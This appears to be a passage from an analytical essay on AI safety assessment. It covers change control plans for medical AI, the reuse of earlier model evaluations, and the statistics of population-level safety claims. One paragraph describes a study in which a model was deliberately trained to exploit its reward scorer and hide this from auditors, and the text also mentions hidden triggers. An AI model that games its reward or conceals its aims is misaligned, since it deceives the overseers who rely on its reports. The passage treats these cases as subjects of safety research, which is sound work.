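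Approving a method also means accepting the risk of every later use of it. Suppose that 20% of retraining attempts produce an unacceptable model, and that the tests wrongly pass 5% of those. Each attempt has a 1% chance of putting an unacceptable model into use. A manufacturer that retrains monthly for five years makes 60 attempts, and the chance that at least one puts such a model into use is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the manufacturer will use the plan. The FDA asks for the expected frequency of updates, and is willing to consider plans in which software installs them automatically.

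Regulators elsewhere are adopting the idea. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical device regulators, recommends acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The EU's AI Act likewise requires no new conformity assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition would allow a very mixed population of possible models.

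### Earlier models and models trained for study

Developers also decide for themselves when an earlier assessment is still good enough. Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, the company concluded that the model met neither condition when compared with Claude Opus 4, but it still tested the new model.

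This rule measures similarity by the amount of development since the last assessment. That is a sensible way to decide whether a model might have acquired a dangerous ability, but a poor guide to its behaviour, because even narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. The tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.1 itself were therefore important evidence, even though the policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. The research organisation METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe models in a template for developers' safety policies, so other companies may adopt similar rules.

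Researchers also get evidence from models they have deliberately made unsafe. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden aim, and three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

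Suppose a developer audits a new model, finds nothing, and cites this experiment as evidence that the audit would have found a hidden aim. That claim concerns the population of models with hidden aims, and the experiment sampled only one of them. Even if the three successful teams had each examined a different model, the audit could still miss up to 63% of such models, at 95% confidence. Like Alder's auditors, the developer would also need evidence that accidental faults are as easy to catch as deliberate ones.

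### Training claims and model claims in safety-case frameworks

Published frameworks for safety cases differ in how much they rely on claims about training. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on them very little. It uses an "inability argument" that a system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The main evidence is tests showing that the trained model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, along with a report from outside testers. The sketch describes the training, including the amount of computing and the use of human feedback, only to identify which system the safety case covers.

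A developer's claim that it followed its own safety framework is also a claim about process, and Buhl and colleagues do not consider it sufficient by itself.

The BIG argument, which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published in 2025, gives training a larger role. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the framework covers an AI system's social effects as well as its technical safety. For machine-learning components, it draws on AMLAS, an earlier York method. Developers using AMLAS argue that their training data are suitable and that they had good reasons for their choice of model and training settings. They then argue separately, from data not used in training, that the finished model meets its safety requirements.

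This separation is useful because the two arguments can fail independently. Good data and sensible settings can still produce a bad model, as the collapsed sensor classifiers showed. A model can also pass its tests despite careless training, but the developer then has less reason to expect it to behave well on inputs the tests didn't cover.

A reliability assessment model developed by researchers at the University of Liverpool and elsewhere deals almost entirely with the trained model. It divides the possible inputs to a classifier into small cells and estimates

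probability of failure = Σ (probability that an input falls in cell i) × (failure rate in cell i)

If 99% of inputs fall in cells where the classifier fails once in 10,000 times, and 1% fall in cells where it fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is about 0.06%, and the rare cells contribute more than four-fifths of it. The cell probabilities describe how people will use the classifier, while the failure rates describe one set of weights. After retraining, the assessor could keep the probabilities but would need to estimate the failure rates again. The method doesn't require a good training recipe or use one as evidence of safety.

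### One population-level step, written out

Even the inability argument contains a claim about other models. After a model's release, people find better ways of prompting it and connect it to new tools, so it may become more capable without any change to its weights. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for this with a buffer, requiring the model to be safe even after a year of such expected improvements and a limited amount of extra training. The evidence for the buffer includes an extrapolation of past trends in other models.

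The part of the argument about prompting and tools needs at least four premises. Let m be the gap between the model's current capabilities and the level at which it would become dangerous.

| Premise | What it concerns | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model is now below the dangerous level by a margin of m | The deployed model | Tests by people who try hard to bring out its abilities |
| At most a share p of earlier models improved by more than m in the year after release | The population | Tests of many earlier models at release and again a year later, on the same scale |
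| Nothing suggests that this model will improve more than they did | Its similarity to the population | A comparison of how it and the earlier models respond to new prompts and tools |
| A model below the dangerous level is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Any model with such capabilities | Expert analysis of how a catastrophe could happen |

If the first three premises are true, direct inference gives a probability of at least 1 − p that the model will stay below the dangerous level for a year. The fourth premise links this probability to the limit on catastrophic risk.

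Suppose a developer retests 20 earlier models after a year and finds that none has improved by more than m. If the models are independent observations, the upper limit on p is still 14% at 95% confidence. They probably aren't independent, because a new way of prompting often improves many models at once. If the 20 models came out over five years, the developer may have only about five independent observations, and the upper limit rises to 45%.

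The sketch limits the risk of catastrophe to one in ten million per year. If the model has a 45% chance of crossing the dangerous level, meeting that limit requires a model that has crossed it to have less than about a one in 4.5 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and few people would call a level with so little risk dangerous. The developer could choose a larger m, since improvements of that size are less likely, but would then have to withhold some models that are probably safe.

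The third premise is the hardest to support. A new model may have learned to use tools in a way that earlier models could not, and might then gain far more from a new tool than they did. The developer can look for early signs by giving the old and new models the same recent improvements and comparing the gains, but this comparison cannot include techniques not yet invented.

Developers could at least check whether their earlier buffers were large enough. The European Commission's Code gives some support for this check. It requires a safety margin that accounts for capability improvements after an assessment, and it lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as another source of uncertainty. A developer whose forecasts have usually been too low should widen its next buffer.

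### Whether to allow such steps

Repeating every test on every model would take a lot of time and labor. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of a large-scale risk, and a developer may release several versions of a model. The Code also provides for developers who look for qualified outside evaluators and find none. If such evaluators are scarce, they will probably do more good examining the most capable new model than repeating their work on a weaker one.

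Delaying updates can also be dangerous. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how a medical model that never changes becomes less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. Under current EU rules, an update may require a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models are never updated. A regulator who insists on a complete reassessment may therefore leave patients with an older, less accurate model. This is a strong argument for change control plans, especially since each update must still pass its own tests.

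The case from accumulated experience is weaker. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 had an approved plan. Even if every plan had worked perfectly so far, that would be modest evidence about the next one. Frontier developers have fewer models to learn from, and a year without a known disaster doesn't establish that a model met a limit of one in ten million.

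The main objection to population claims is that each generation of models may differ from the last in ways that matter for safety. Both regulators partly avoid this problem. The EU's rule applies only to models that are no more capable than the reference model, apart from minor increases, and the FDA's plans cover only listed changes within the same intended use, so neither would let a developer use an older model's safety to exempt a far more capable one from assessment. A safety case that extrapolates from small models or earlier generations has no such limit, so the developer needs to explain why greater capability would not change the result.

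There is also no agreed measure of similarity. A device like Fibresolve answers one question about one kind of scan, so researchers can run two versions on the same patients and count the disagreements. A general-purpose model can receive almost any request, and two models with equal benchmark scores may refuse different requests. Regulators could require developers to give both models the same few thousand unsafe prompts and collect repeated answers to each, as Chang and colleagues did. This would take little work compared with a full assessment and would test tendencies as well as capabilities, but it would still miss a hidden trigger.
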